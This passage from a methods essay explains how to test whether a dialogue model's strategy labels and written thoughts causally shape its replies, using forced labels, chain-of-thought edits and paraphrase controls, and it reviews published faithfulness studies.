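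Single turns would be the best starting point. In a whole session, a borrowed strategy changes the client's next answer and therefore every later context, so the two arms soon contain different conversations. Sessions also need large samples. If MindfulMI succeeded with 47% of clients when it used its own thoughts and 40% when it used borrowed ones, an experimenter would need about 780 simulated clients in each arm to detect the difference reliably, about four times as many as Yang and colleagues used.

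## Replacing the strategy label and watching the utterance change

Borrowing strategies from other dialogues can show whether the content of a strategy step matters, but not what each strategy does. To test that, a researcher can take one context at a time, hold the conversation and instructions fixed, force a label in place of the one the model would have written, and sample many utterances. She repeats this for every other label, then has a classifier identify the strategy in each utterance without seeing the label.

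### Adherence and effect in one context

The results fit in a table with a row for each forced label and a column for each strategy the model delivered. In this invented example, a client says that work has been hard lately, and the researcher samples 100 utterances under each of three labels:

| Forced label | Delivered a question | Delivered a reflection | Delivered a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
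| "question" | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| "reflection" | 60 | 34 | 6 |
| "suggestion" | 52 | 12 | 36 |

The model asks a question in 88% of samples under the label "question" and in 60 of the 100 samples under "reflection", so changing the label from "reflection" to "question" raises the share of questions by only 28 percentage points. The 88% adherence rate alone overstates the label's effect because, in this context, the model mostly asks questions under either label.

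A label can also have a sizeable effect even when adherence is low. The model reflects in 34% of samples under "reflection" and 9% under "question". The "reflection" label therefore raises the rate of reflections by 25 percentage points, nearly as much as the "question" label raises the rate of questions. Ranking the labels by adherence would put "question" far ahead, although all three have similar effects.

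An effect also depends on the label used for comparison. "Question" raises the share of questions by 28 points compared with "reflection" and by 36 compared with "suggestion". To compare two whole rows, the researcher can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For "question" and "reflection", that gives (28 + 25 + 3) / 2 = 28 points. The distance is 0 if the two labels lead to the same mix of strategies and 100 if they never lead to the same strategy.

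With 100 samples per label, the standard error of the difference in questions is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.059

The 95% interval runs from about 16 to 40 points, so the label clearly has some effect in this context, but the effect could be modest or fairly large. Halving the interval's width would take 400 samples per label.

The total variation distance can't be negative, so random variation pushes it up. If the model asked a question 70% of the time under both labels, two batches of 100 utterances would still differ by about 5 points on average. The researcher can measure this effect by running the same label twice and comparing the two batches.

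### Deciding which strategy the model delivered

The table also depends on how the classifier treats utterances that contain several strategies. Data in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) show how much this matters. The paper studies how assistants respond when a user's known preferences become doubtful or change. One of its five strategies, "exploit", means acting directly on a preference the user has stated before.

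Averaged across eight models, "exploit" was the main strategy in 83% of replies when the preference was settled, 59% when it was doubtful and 52% when the user had revised it. When Dey and colleagues instead counted every reply that contained "exploit" anywhere, the figures were 90%, 91% and 86%. The drop from settled to revised preferences was therefore 31 points by the first count but only 4 points by the second. The models usually kept acting on the old preference and added a question or a hedge.

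Those figures compare situations rather than forced labels, but a forced-label table involves the same choice of which strategies to count. Counting only the main strategy makes each row add up to 100, but misses a reflection that the model adds before its question. Counting every strategy can make a row add up to more than 100. Reporting both counts would show whether a label replaces one strategy with another or only adds a sentence.

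Taggers can also confuse closely related strategies. *Beyond Reflection* (2026), a study of text-based counselling in Japanese, found that its language-model tagger often confused paraphrase with reflection. The tagger's kappa with two human annotators was 0.710 and 0.687, compared with 0.674 between the annotators. If a researcher forced each label in turn on a dialogue model and classified the resulting utterances with such a tagger, it would count some paraphrases as reflections and vice versa, making the labels' effects look smaller. She could merge the two strategies or correct for the tagger's known error rates.

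### From one context to many

An effect measured in one conversation may not hold in the next. The researcher therefore calculates the difference separately in each context and averages the results. For context i, the difference in questions is

dᵢ = p(question | cᵢ, "question") − p(question | cᵢ, "reflection")

The precision of the average depends more on the number of contexts than on the number of samples in each. With n contexts and m samples per label in each, its variance is roughly

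(variance of the effect between contexts) / n + (variance from sampling) / (n × m)

Suppose the effect varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the sampling variance is about the same as in the invented example. With 1,000 samples per label spread over 10 contexts, the 95% interval extends about 16 points either side of the average. Spreading the same number of samples over 100 contexts reduces this to about 6 points. Many samples from one context are useful for studying that context, but they provide little evidence about conversations in general.

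Turns from the same conversation resemble one another, so the researcher shouldn't count them as independent contexts. Dey and colleagues accounted for this when they compared situations, using a regression that nested turns within conversations and conversations within simulated users.

The average can also be misleading. An average effect of 28 points could mean that the label adds 28 points in every context, or that it completely determines the utterance in 28% of contexts and does nothing in the rest. A counsellor who wants to rely on the label needs to know which is true. The contexts should be a random sample of the conversations in which people will use the model, because contexts chosen for their ambiguity will probably exaggerate the label's influence.

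### Random strategies in emotional support

Researchers were replacing strategies in dialogue models well before the current generation of language models, but they mostly measured the quality of the replies. Liu and colleagues came closest to a forced-label experiment in their study of emotional support, because they changed the token where the model normally writes its own strategy.

Their automatic test compared three versions of BlenderBot, a small dialogue model, on how closely its replies matched those of the human supporters:

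| Strategy token before the reply | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None, in a model trained without tokens | 5.45 | 15.43 |
| Chosen by the model | 5.35 | 15.46 |
| Taken from the human supporter's turn | 6.31 | 17.90 |

The last two rows come from a model trained in the same way, with only the source of the token changed, so the 2.44-point gain in ROUGE-L is evidence that the token affected the words. The same change raised ROUGE-L by only 0.73 points in DialoGPT, the other model tested. Neither figure measures how often the model carried out the strategy.

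Liu and colleagues then had people chat with two versions of BlenderBot and say which they preferred. One version chose its own strategies. The other picked them at random, in the same proportions as in the human conversations, so questions were common and paraphrases rare. People preferred the version that chose its own strategies in 56 of 100 comparisons and the random version in 36, and called the rest ties.

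This result is also evidence of a causal effect. If the tokens had made no difference to the replies, people would have been choosing between two identical chatbots. The difference probably came mostly from timing, since the model's own mix of strategies was close to the human mix. The test may understate the effect, because a random strategy would match the model's own choice in about 15% of turns.

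However, people also found the random version less fluent, by 53 to 35, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The preference may therefore reflect worse sentences as well as bad timing. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, lists the measures used in the study. They cover overlap with human replies, fluency, and how well the chatbot identified problems, comforted people and made suggestions, but not whether each reply matched its token.

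### Expert and random decisions in maths tutoring

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with larger models in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. They worked with maths teachers to break a tutor's response to a pupil's mistake into three decisions: what kind of error it is, which strategy to use, and what the strategy should achieve. Models then wrote a one-sentence reply based on no decisions, an expert's decisions, the model's own decisions or random ones.

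Teachers compared each reply with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour the new reply. They didn't know who or what had written it. These are the average scores across four criteria, including usefulness and care:

| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Expert's | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Model's own | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
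| Random | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The expert and random conditions used the same prompt template, so GPT-4's drop from 0.83 to 0.26 must come from the decisions themselves. That drop of about two-thirds is consistent with the 67% in the paper's introduction, but not with the 97% in its abstract. The paper also reports that expert decisions significantly improved every model's overall score, but in the table Llama 2's score fell slightly.

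GPT-3.5's scores show why reply quality is a poor measure of whether a model follows a strategy. Its replies scored almost the same with its own decisions as with random ones. It might have ignored both, or it might have followed both and scored similarly because its own decisions were poor. Wang and colleagues found that it overwhelmingly chose to correct the mistake, whereas the experts used a wide variety of approaches.

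The analysis of wording comes closer to showing how the replies differed. When GPT-4 followed its own decisions, its most distinctive word pairs came from asking pupils to explain how they had arrived at an answer. When it followed random decisions, they included "good try" and "that's right". Every pupil had just made a mistake, so "that's right" may have come from "affirm the correct answer", one of the eleven strategies.

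A single reply is harder to interpret. When one pupil thought that 15 − 6 was 11, GPT-4, given random decisions, replied that the correct answer was 9. That reply would fit "provide a minor correction" well and "ask a question" badly, but the printed example omits the decision GPT-4 was given. The researchers also generated only one reply for each context and set of decisions, always choosing the most probable token, so the study can't show how the distribution of replies shifted.

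### A dialogue system with adherence built in

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids the question of whether a model follows its strategy, because it presents a system built to do so. Its agents haggle over second-hand goods. A manager module chooses a "coarse dialogue act", such as propose(price=150). A generator then retrieves a suitable sentence that a person wrote in a similar conversation, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the price.

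The generator considers only sentences that the system has already classed as the act the manager chose, such as "inquire". Adherence is therefore close to 100% by construction, at least by the system's own definitions. Those definitions are rough, because a simple set of rules treats a sentence as an inquiry if it starts with a word such as "what", "do" or "are", and can treat one as giving information just because it follows an inquiry.

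With this control, He and colleagues could change an agent's behaviour by training only the manager. When they rewarded the agent for longer conversations, it asked more questions. As a buyer, it asked one in 42.4% of its utterances, compared with 30.2% for the other models. Similar training on words instead of acts ruined the agent's language. Under two of the three rewards they tried, the agent wrote only three different sentences.

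A system like this could serve as a positive control for a forced-label experiment. The researcher already knows that swapping "inquire" for "propose" changes what the agent does, so the effect she measures with her classifier should be nearly 100 points. If it is 80, classifier errors are probably reducing the measured effect, and they may do the same when she tests a language model.

### Strategies imposed on recent models

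Current language models are very good at carrying out a strategy given in the prompt. Dey and colleagues gave eight models an acceptable strategy for each situation, and the models' replies used it on 95% of turns. Without this help, the main strategy was acceptable in 83.1% of replies when the user's preference was settled but only 36.9% when it was doubtful.

These figures show how adherence differs from effect in real data. If models follow the supplied strategy equally often in both situations, the instruction adds only about 12 points when the preference is settled, because the models would usually have acted that way anyway, and at least 58 points when the preference is doubtful. A 95% adherence rate would not distinguish the two cases.

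In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) replaced the label for a student's misconception instead of a strategy label. They told AI maths tutors which misconception a simulated student had, and in some dialogues deliberately gave them the wrong one. The tutors' success rate barely changed. They conclude that there is little evidence that these models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, reliably used the diagnosis.

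That seems to conflict with the large drop that Wang and colleagues found with random decisions, but the two studies measured very different outcomes. Lee and colleagues counted a dialogue as a success if the simulated student, played by GPT-5-mini, solved a new problem afterwards. Because GPT-5-mini can solve school maths problems, a dialogue could count as a success even if the tutor had discussed the wrong misconception at length. Classifying which misconception each tutor addressed would show whether the swapped diagnosis changed the teaching.

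Success rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues assigned tutors one of five teaching strategies, such as giving a counterexample or an analogy, across 2,250 dialogues. Strict answer matching gave a 42.1% success rate, while a language-model judge gave 81.3% for the same dialogues. That gap was larger than the combined effects of the tutor model, the teaching strategy and the diagnosis.

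In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) already generate much of the data needed for a forced-label table. Their system explores a tree of possible conversations by trying several strategies from the same dialogue state. One language model writes the supporter's reply for each strategy, another plays the person who needs support, and a third scores the replies. The system learns to prefer strategies that led to higher scores over the next few turns.

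This training makes sense only if the replies carry out their assigned strategies. If the supporter model wrote nearly the same reply under "question" and "suggestion", any difference between their scores would come from chance, and the system would learn preferences between labels that had no effect on the reply. A classifier that isn't shown the assigned strategies could check this by labelling the replies in the saved trees. Each attempt adds only one sampled reply and response, so there would be little data for any single state, but Zou and colleagues' search covers many states.

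### Instructions and the model's own label

An experiment tests whether a stated strategy drives the next utterance only if the model writes the strategy label itself, for example by starting its turn with "reflection". The model may or may not continue in line with that label. If a prompt instead tells the model to use a reflection, the experiment tests whether the model follows instructions, and high adherence is expected because developers train models to follow them.

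A model can be given even its own choice of strategy as an instruction. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models made their decisions in response to separate prompts, and the researchers then inserted those decisions into the prompt for the reply. GPT-4's score of 0.84 with its own decisions therefore shows how well it replies when told to follow a plan it wrote.

By contrast, *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to name one or more strategies and then write a reply based on them. To run a forced-label experiment with this format, a researcher would keep the prompt unchanged, start the model's output with a label such as "[Question]", and let the model continue. If the interface doesn't allow this, she can sample until the model writes the label on its own, which is equivalent but slower.

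She can also measure the two influences separately by setting them against each other. The prompt tells the model to use a reflection, while the forced label at the start of its output is "question". Two more conditions, in which the instruction and the label agree, complete the design:

| Instruction | Forced label | Share of questions (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "question" | "question" | 95% |
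| "question" | "reflection" | 85% |
| "reflection" | "question" | 20% |
| "reflection" | "reflection" | 5% |

In this example, changing the instruction shifts the share of questions by 75 to 80 points, while changing the label shifts it by only 10 to 15. A study that changed only the instruction would greatly overestimate the influence of the model's own label. The label might matter more in ordinary use, when no instruction names a strategy, so the researcher should also test it without such an instruction.

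Giving a model good instructions about strategies doesn't guarantee that it will choose well. Dey and colleagues tried five prompting methods, including one that had the models reason step by step about the user's preference before replying. None helped consistently, even though the same models almost always complied when told exactly which strategy to use.

### Labels that change more than the words in the slot

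In some systems, swapping a label also changes how the model generates text. Cheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, put a strategy token before each reply, as Liu and colleagues did, but also used the strategy to decide how strongly the reply should draw on facts about the person. Their model computes the probability of each next word with and without these facts. It then multiplies the first probability by

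(probability with the facts / probability without the facts)^α

The value of α is 0 for questions and 0.75 for suggestions. If the facts make the word "pharmacist" four times as likely, the formula multiplies its probability under "suggestion" by another 4^0.75, or about 2.8, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Under "question", the extra factor is 1. If suggestions then mention the person's job more often, either the token or α could be the cause. To isolate the token's effect, a researcher would have to keep α the same under both labels.

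In *FADO* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2022), the strategy can influence the reply by two routes. The generator receives a written description of the predicted strategy instead of a bare token, and the probabilities of all the strategies adjust how the system represents the conversation. Replacing only the description would leave that adjustment in place, so the experiment could miss part of the strategy's influence.

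### Labels the model would not have written

Forcing every label in every context also produces off-distribution edits, such as the label "suggestion" when the client has only said hello. Such a label might have no effect on the utterance or make it incoherent.

Choosing labels at random can easily produce incoherent combinations. Wang and colleagues list 7 error types, 11 strategies and 11 intentions, which makes 847 combinations, and many of them make no sense, such as affirming the correct answer in order to explain the pupil's mistake. GPT-4 scored lower with random decisions than with none, which could mean that it carried out bad plans or that contradictory plans disrupted its responses.

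A researcher can limit the experiment to labels that the model sometimes writes in the same context, for instance at least 5% of the time. If she can see the model's probabilities and each label is a single token, she can read the label's probability directly. Otherwise she has to estimate it by sampling. A label with a probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

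This restriction excludes contexts in which the model always writes the same label. The average effect then applies only to contexts where the label varies, and the researcher should report how many contexts she excluded. She can still force unusual labels in the remaining contexts, but she should analyse those results separately. They may help a developer who wants to override the model's choices, which is a different aim from testing whether those choices shape its replies.

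### Codes in place of names

A model can also respond to a label's name without carrying out the strategy. As the earlier example with the word "reflect" showed, it may just repeat the name and mislead a classifier. The word "question" could also make a question mark more likely through word association, even if the model would not follow a definition of the strategy. That would still be a causal effect of the label, but not the kind a clinician has in mind.

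The researcher can replace the labels with arbitrary codes to separate the effect of a label's name from the effect of its meaning. The instructions might define K7 as asking for more information and M2 as restating what the client has said or felt. The model states its strategy as a code, and the researcher forces K7 in some samples and M2 in others. The instructions always contain both definitions, so the researcher changes only the forced code.

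The codes themselves might have some influence, so the researcher should swap their meanings in half of the runs. Here are invented results for the share of utterances that ask a question:

| | After K7 | After M2 |
|---|---|---|
| K7 means "question", M2 means "reflection" | 82% | 60% |
| K7 means "reflection", M2 means "question" | 62% | 78% |

The average is 80% after the code that means "question" and 61% after the code that means "reflection", so the meaning has an effect of 19 points. Grouped by code instead, the average is 72% after K7 and 69% after M2, so the choice of code has an effect of only 3 points. If the ordinary labels produced an effect of 28 points in the same contexts, the other 9 might come from word associations. But the model might sometimes fail to look up the right definition, which would make the effect of the meaning look too small. For the same reason, an effect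 near zero with codes wouldn't prove that the ordinary labels have no effect.

To check whether the model understands the codes, the researcher can put one in an instruction, such as "use strategy K7". If the model follows the instruction but ignores the same code in its own output, misunderstanding the definition doesn't explain the failure. The researcher should also confirm that the model writes sensible codes on its own, because otherwise the forced codes will be off-distribution edits.

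Models trained on special strategy tokens already use something like these codes. A newly added token normally has no meaning until training links it to examples, and the model can't copy its name into a reply as an ordinary word. Replacing the token with a description, as Peng and colleagues did, gives the model more information about the strategy but also words to copy.

### Comparing forced labels with the model's own

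The researcher can check her method by comparing the utterances that follow a forced label with those that follow the same label when the model wrote it itself in the same context. In an ordinary language model, the two sets of utterances should have the same distribution. If questions followed 88% of forced "question" labels but 98% of self-written ones, with several hundred samples of each, the gap would indicate that something else differs between the two conditions.

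A small formatting error could explain why a forced label affects the utterance differently from the same label written by the model. For instance, the researcher might have typed a space or a line break that the model doesn't usually write after its label. A more interesting explanation is hidden reasoning before the label, since a forced label has no such reasoning behind it or may contradict it. If the researcher has access to the hidden reasoning, she can save it from one sample and swap only the label that follows, although the new label may be one the model would be unlikely to write after that reasoning.

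How much the label matters in practice also depends on how often the model writes each one. In the invented example, changing "reflection" to "question" adds 28 points to the share of questions. If the model writes "question" 95% of the time in that context and "reflection" the rest of the time, it asks a question in 86.6% of its utterances, and always forcing "question" would raise this only to 88%. If it wrote each label half the time, forcing "question" would raise the share from 74% to 88%. Changing a label can therefore have a large effect even when labels account for little of the variation in what the model says, because the model almost always writes the same one.

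## Editing the written thought before the model speaks

A free-text thought is harder to change than a strategy label, which a researcher can swap for another from the same list. The thought may contain a description of the client, a comparison of two strategies, a choice between them and even a draft of part of the reply. To find out which of these parts affect the utterance, a researcher edits the thought, puts it back where the model wrote it, and compares the model's next utterance with the one that followed the original thought.

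### Six kinds of edit

Suppose a client has just told a support model about a death in her family. The model writes this invented thought: "Her mother died last month and she sounds worn out. She isn't ready for advice. I'll reflect her sadness before I ask anything." A researcher could edit it in six ways:

| Edit | What the thought becomes | What a different utterance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
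| Truncate it | It ends after "She isn't ready for advice" | The plan adds something to the assessment |
| Insert an error | "Her father died last month" | The model takes facts from the thought as well as from the conversation |
| Negate the plan | "I won't reflect her sadness before I ask anything" | The model uses the plan |
| Replace the plan | "I'll suggest a bereavement group" | The model carries out whatever plan it finds |
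| Paraphrase it | "She's exhausted after her mother's death, and advice can wait. First I'll mirror how sad she is" | The wording matters, apart from its meaning |
| Substitute filler | A row of dots of the same length | The content matters, not just the extra computation |

Replacing the plan gives the clearest prediction, because the researcher knows which strategy to look for. Negating the plan rules out only one strategy and leaves the word "reflect" in the thought. If truncating the thought doesn't change the utterance, the model may still have been using the plan, since the remaining sentences already suggest a reflection.

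The researcher also has to decide whether to let the model continue thinking after the edit. If the model continues, it can rewrite a plan that the edit removed. It can't correct an error in its written thought if it has to speak immediately.

### What the edits showed in question answering

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter assistant write about four sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions from eight tests. They truncated this reasoning, inserted errors into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler.

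To test truncation, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. To test errors, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one problem about television ownership, the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%, found that 6% was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

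Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. They reported the area above this curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does. These are the results for five of the tests:

| Test | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
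| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.77 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The assistant's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic test, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so answer quality is a poor measure of the reasoning's influence here too.

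Filler dots, in rows as long as the longest reasoning, did not improve accuracy, although this is a 2023 result for one model. Accuracy also stayed about the same when a separate model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question and the assistant wrote the rest.

However, the paraphrase results can't serve as a baseline for the inserted mistakes, because they measure accuracy rather than how often the answer changes. If paraphrasing made five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same although ten answers had changed. The assistant also sampled new text after each mistake, so some answers would probably have changed even without the mistake. Resampling would be a much bigger problem in dialogue, where two samples from the same context almost always differ.

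Researchers still use these tests. For example, *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) uses truncation to measure faithfulness. But findings about which models depend on their reasoning have changed. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models mostly depended on it less. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

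Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models and found no such pattern with size. On school maths problems, the share of deletions that changed the answer, which they call "necessity", was 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini but 9% for GPT-5.4, and 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B but 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is plausible, but the models in each pair differ in other ways too.

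A model can also depend on its written thought as a whole without depending on any single sentence in it. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a single sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. So if a researcher deletes the plan from a counsellor model's thought and the reply doesn't change, she can't conclude that the whole thought had no effect.

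Asking a model to justify its steps did not make it depend on them much more. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. On 100 sentiment questions, the share of steps that were necessary rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. That rise could easily be noise, since their other baseline measurements of this model on the same task gave 10.8% and 11.9%. The model also wrote more steps, 17.6 on average compared with 12.3, so the number of necessary steps per answer may have risen from about 1.7 to 2.7.

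Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness "cannot be prompted into existence", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and one task. But a developer who adds "justify your plan" to a counselling prompt shouldn't assume that the longer thoughts will influence the replies more.

### Valid and corrupted explanations in dialogue

The closest experiment in dialogue is older and used much smaller models. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a response model assigns a higher probability to a reply after a sensible explanation of it than after a corrupted one.

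The researchers took 300 conversations from each of four datasets: DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues, MuTual and a set based on SocialIQA. A separate model wrote about 6,000 short explanations for the last turns. Three annotators checked each explanation, and the researchers kept the 1,560 that all three accepted. In one conversation, a man who has sold his house says he is happy and hiring an estate agent was a good idea. The explanation is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy".

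Zhou and colleagues corrupted the explanations in six ways. Three of them left fluent sentences with bad logic:

- swapping cause and effect ("I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house")
- negating the link ("does not cause")
- using an explanation that the annotators had rejected ("I am in a house causes I am so happy").

The other three produced nonsense by shuffling the words, reversing their order or dropping 30% of them.

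The response models didn't write anything new. Each model read the conversation and an explanation, and Zhou and colleagues computed how likely it found the existing reply. For a reply of m tokens, the loss per token is

loss = −(1/m) × Σ log p(token i | conversation, explanation, earlier tokens)

A lower loss means a more likely reply. If a model used the explanation's logic, the valid version should usually give the lower loss, whereas by chance it would do so half the time.

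Across all models and datasets, the valid explanation was favored over the illogical ones in 39% to 64% of comparisons. DialoGPT did best, at 57% to 64%, but the average difference in loss between its valid and illogical explanations was never more than 0.03 per token. When the alternative was nonsense, DialoGPT favored the valid explanation 71% to 87% of the time. BlenderBot, a version of which Liu and colleagues trained on strategy tokens, did so only 41% to 49% of the time. People given a sample of the comparisons were right 90% to 100% of the time.

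The failure doesn't seem to come from lack of practice with the format. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on half the explanations, and it still scored only about 60% against illogical ones.

These results suggest that the explanations' logic had little influence on the models' replies, but they're weak evidence about a current model that writes its own thoughts. The explanations came from another model whose input included the reply, and they often repeat part of it. For example, the man's reply repeats "I am so happy" from the explanation nearly word for word. Swapping cause and effect keeps that phrase intact, while shuffling the words breaks it up. Shuffling may have affected DialoGPT mainly because it could no longer copy the phrase.

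None of the six corruptions was a paraphrase, so the study also can't show how much a change in wording alone would have raised the loss.

### Measuring a change when no single answer flips

In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can simply check whether the answer changed from B to C. Replies to the grieving client are harder to compare because different wordings can serve the same strategy. "You must miss her terribly" and "It sounds as though the last month has worn you out" are both reflections. If the researcher counted every change of wording, nearly all edits would seem to matter.

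She can instead sample many utterances after each version of the thought and have a classifier identify the strategy each one delivers, as in the forced-label experiments. This measures what a clinician cares about, but it takes many samples, inherits the classifier's errors, and misses changes within a strategy, such as a reflection becoming colder.

A researcher can also keep the original utterance and compute its likelihood after the edited thought, as Zhou and colleagues did with human replies. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide, but it doesn't require a classifier or new samples. It can detect very small changes, but it doesn't show what they are.

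There is a mathematical reason for that. Let t be the original thought and t′ the edited one. If the researcher averages over many utterances u that the model wrote after t, then

average of [log p(u | c, t) − log p(u | c, t′)] = KL divergence between the two distributions of utterances

The KL divergence measures how different two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So any edit that changes the distribution of utterances will make the original utterances less likely on average, even if it only affects their style.

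Scoring two plausible utterances, a reflection and a question, helps separate the strategy's effect from other effects of the edit. Suppose their log-probabilities are −30 and −33 after a plan to reflect, but −38 and −35 after the thought is edited into a plan to ask. Both utterances have become less likely, perhaps because the new thought reads oddly. But the reflection's log-probability was 3 higher than the question's before the edit and is 3 lower after it. Any disruption that changes both log-probabilities equally cancels out of the difference between them.

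### The paraphrase control

A paraphrase control is an edit that changes a thought's wording but not its meaning. It measures the effect of editing as such. Suppose a researcher finds these losses for the original utterance (the figures are invented):

| Thought before the utterance | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.50 |
| Plan reversed | 1.62 |
| Paraphrase with the same plan | 1.60 |

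Reversing the plan raises the loss by 0.12, but paraphrasing it raises the loss by 0.10, so only 0.02 is due to the plan's meaning. Without the paraphrase as a control, the researcher would have attributed the full 0.12 to meaning.

Even so, 0.02 per token may matter, because over an utterance of 20 tokens it adds up to 0.4, which divides the utterance's probability by about 1.5. Suppose the model reflects 80% of the time after the paraphrase, and reversing the plan changes only how often it reflects, not how it words its reflections. The share of reflections would then fall to about 54%. The choice of strategy may depend on a few tokens at the start of an utterance, while the loss per token averages over the whole utterance, so the researcher should measure the delivered strategy too.

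She also needs enough contexts. If the difference between the two edits has a standard deviation of 0.15 across contexts, the 95% interval from 100 contexts runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. With 400 contexts, it runs from about 0.005 to 0.035.

Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of a reversed plan isolates the effect of meaning only if both edits disrupt the thought to a similar degree. A researcher can reverse a plan by changing two or three words, but a paraphrase often changes most of the words in the thought. The subtraction would then remove too much, and the estimated effect of meaning could even be negative. The researcher can avoid this by rewording the whole thought in both versions and reversing the plan in only one.

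Some of the 0.10 may also be a real effect of the thought. If the thought contains a draft of the reply, as MIThinker's sometimes do, a paraphrase may remove that draft, making the original utterance less likely. The researcher can separate this effect from general disruption by using a second paraphrase that leaves the draft unchanged.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests reasoning models with adversarial changes to their chain of thought, and with benign and neutral changes for comparison.

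### From thought to decision, and from decision to turn

An edit to a thought may fail to change the utterance for two different reasons. The model may reach the same decision despite the new assessment, or it may reach a new decision and not carry it out. If d is the decision that ends a thought t, the two links appear as separate factors:

p(u | c, t) = Σ p(d | c, t) × p(u | c, t, d), summed over all decisions d

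Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both links in language models that played Texas Hold'em poker. Before acting, some players had to write their reasoning and then their decision, such as "call" or "raise", on a separate line.

The models' actions almost always matched their written decisions. The mismatch rate was 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. When Wang ignored the decision line and had a program look for phrases such as "should raise" in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rates were 22% to 33%, because players often mention several actions before choosing one and the program picked the wrong one. A dialogue researcher would have the same trouble with a thought like "I could ask about her family, but it's better to reflect", so it helps to have the model write its decision on a separate line.

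The link from reasoning to decision was much weaker. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call) and a rule. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, the model estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.25, so its rule required a raise. It called instead, describing 0.42 as "not significantly above" the raising threshold of 0.30.

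Mistakes like this made up 65% of the wrong decisions that Wang could interpret. Another 19% came from bad estimates of the chance of winning, and 16% were borderline cases. The model chose the reference action in 60.6% of 791 decisions, so at most about a quarter of its decisions broke its own rule in this way. In 97% of these rule-breaking decisions, it chose a more passive action than the rule required, which suggests that general caution overrode the written reasoning.

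Wang didn't edit any reasoning, so the study shows that the players' reasoning and actions are consistent, but not that the reasoning causes the actions. The near-perfect second link, from reasoning to action, may also not carry over from poker to dialogue. A player that has written "raise" only has to repeat the word, but a counsellor model that has written "reflect" has to compose a reflection and could easily write something else.

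Edits can test both links in dialogue, from assessment to decision and from decision to utterance. The researcher first changes the assessment, for example from "she isn't ready for advice" to "she's ready for next steps", and lets the model write its own decision. The researcher then keeps the assessment fixed and replaces the decision, which is much like forcing a label.

Suppose the new assessment lowers the share of decisions to reflect from 90% to 70%, and the other decisions are all to ask a question. The model delivers a reflection 95% of the time after deciding to reflect and 15% of the time after deciding to ask. The share of reflections then falls from 87% to 71%. That 16-point drop is the product of a weak link from assessment to decision (20 points) and a strong link from decision to utterance (80 points). A researcher who measured only the final drop might think the model mostly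 ignores its decisions.

This calculation assumes that the assessment affects the utterance only through the decision. To check this, the researcher can force the same decision after both assessments. If the utterances still differ, the assessment also has a direct effect. A direct effect on content is likely, since a thought that mentions exhaustion may lead the model to mention it too.

### Errors that the model repairs or ignores

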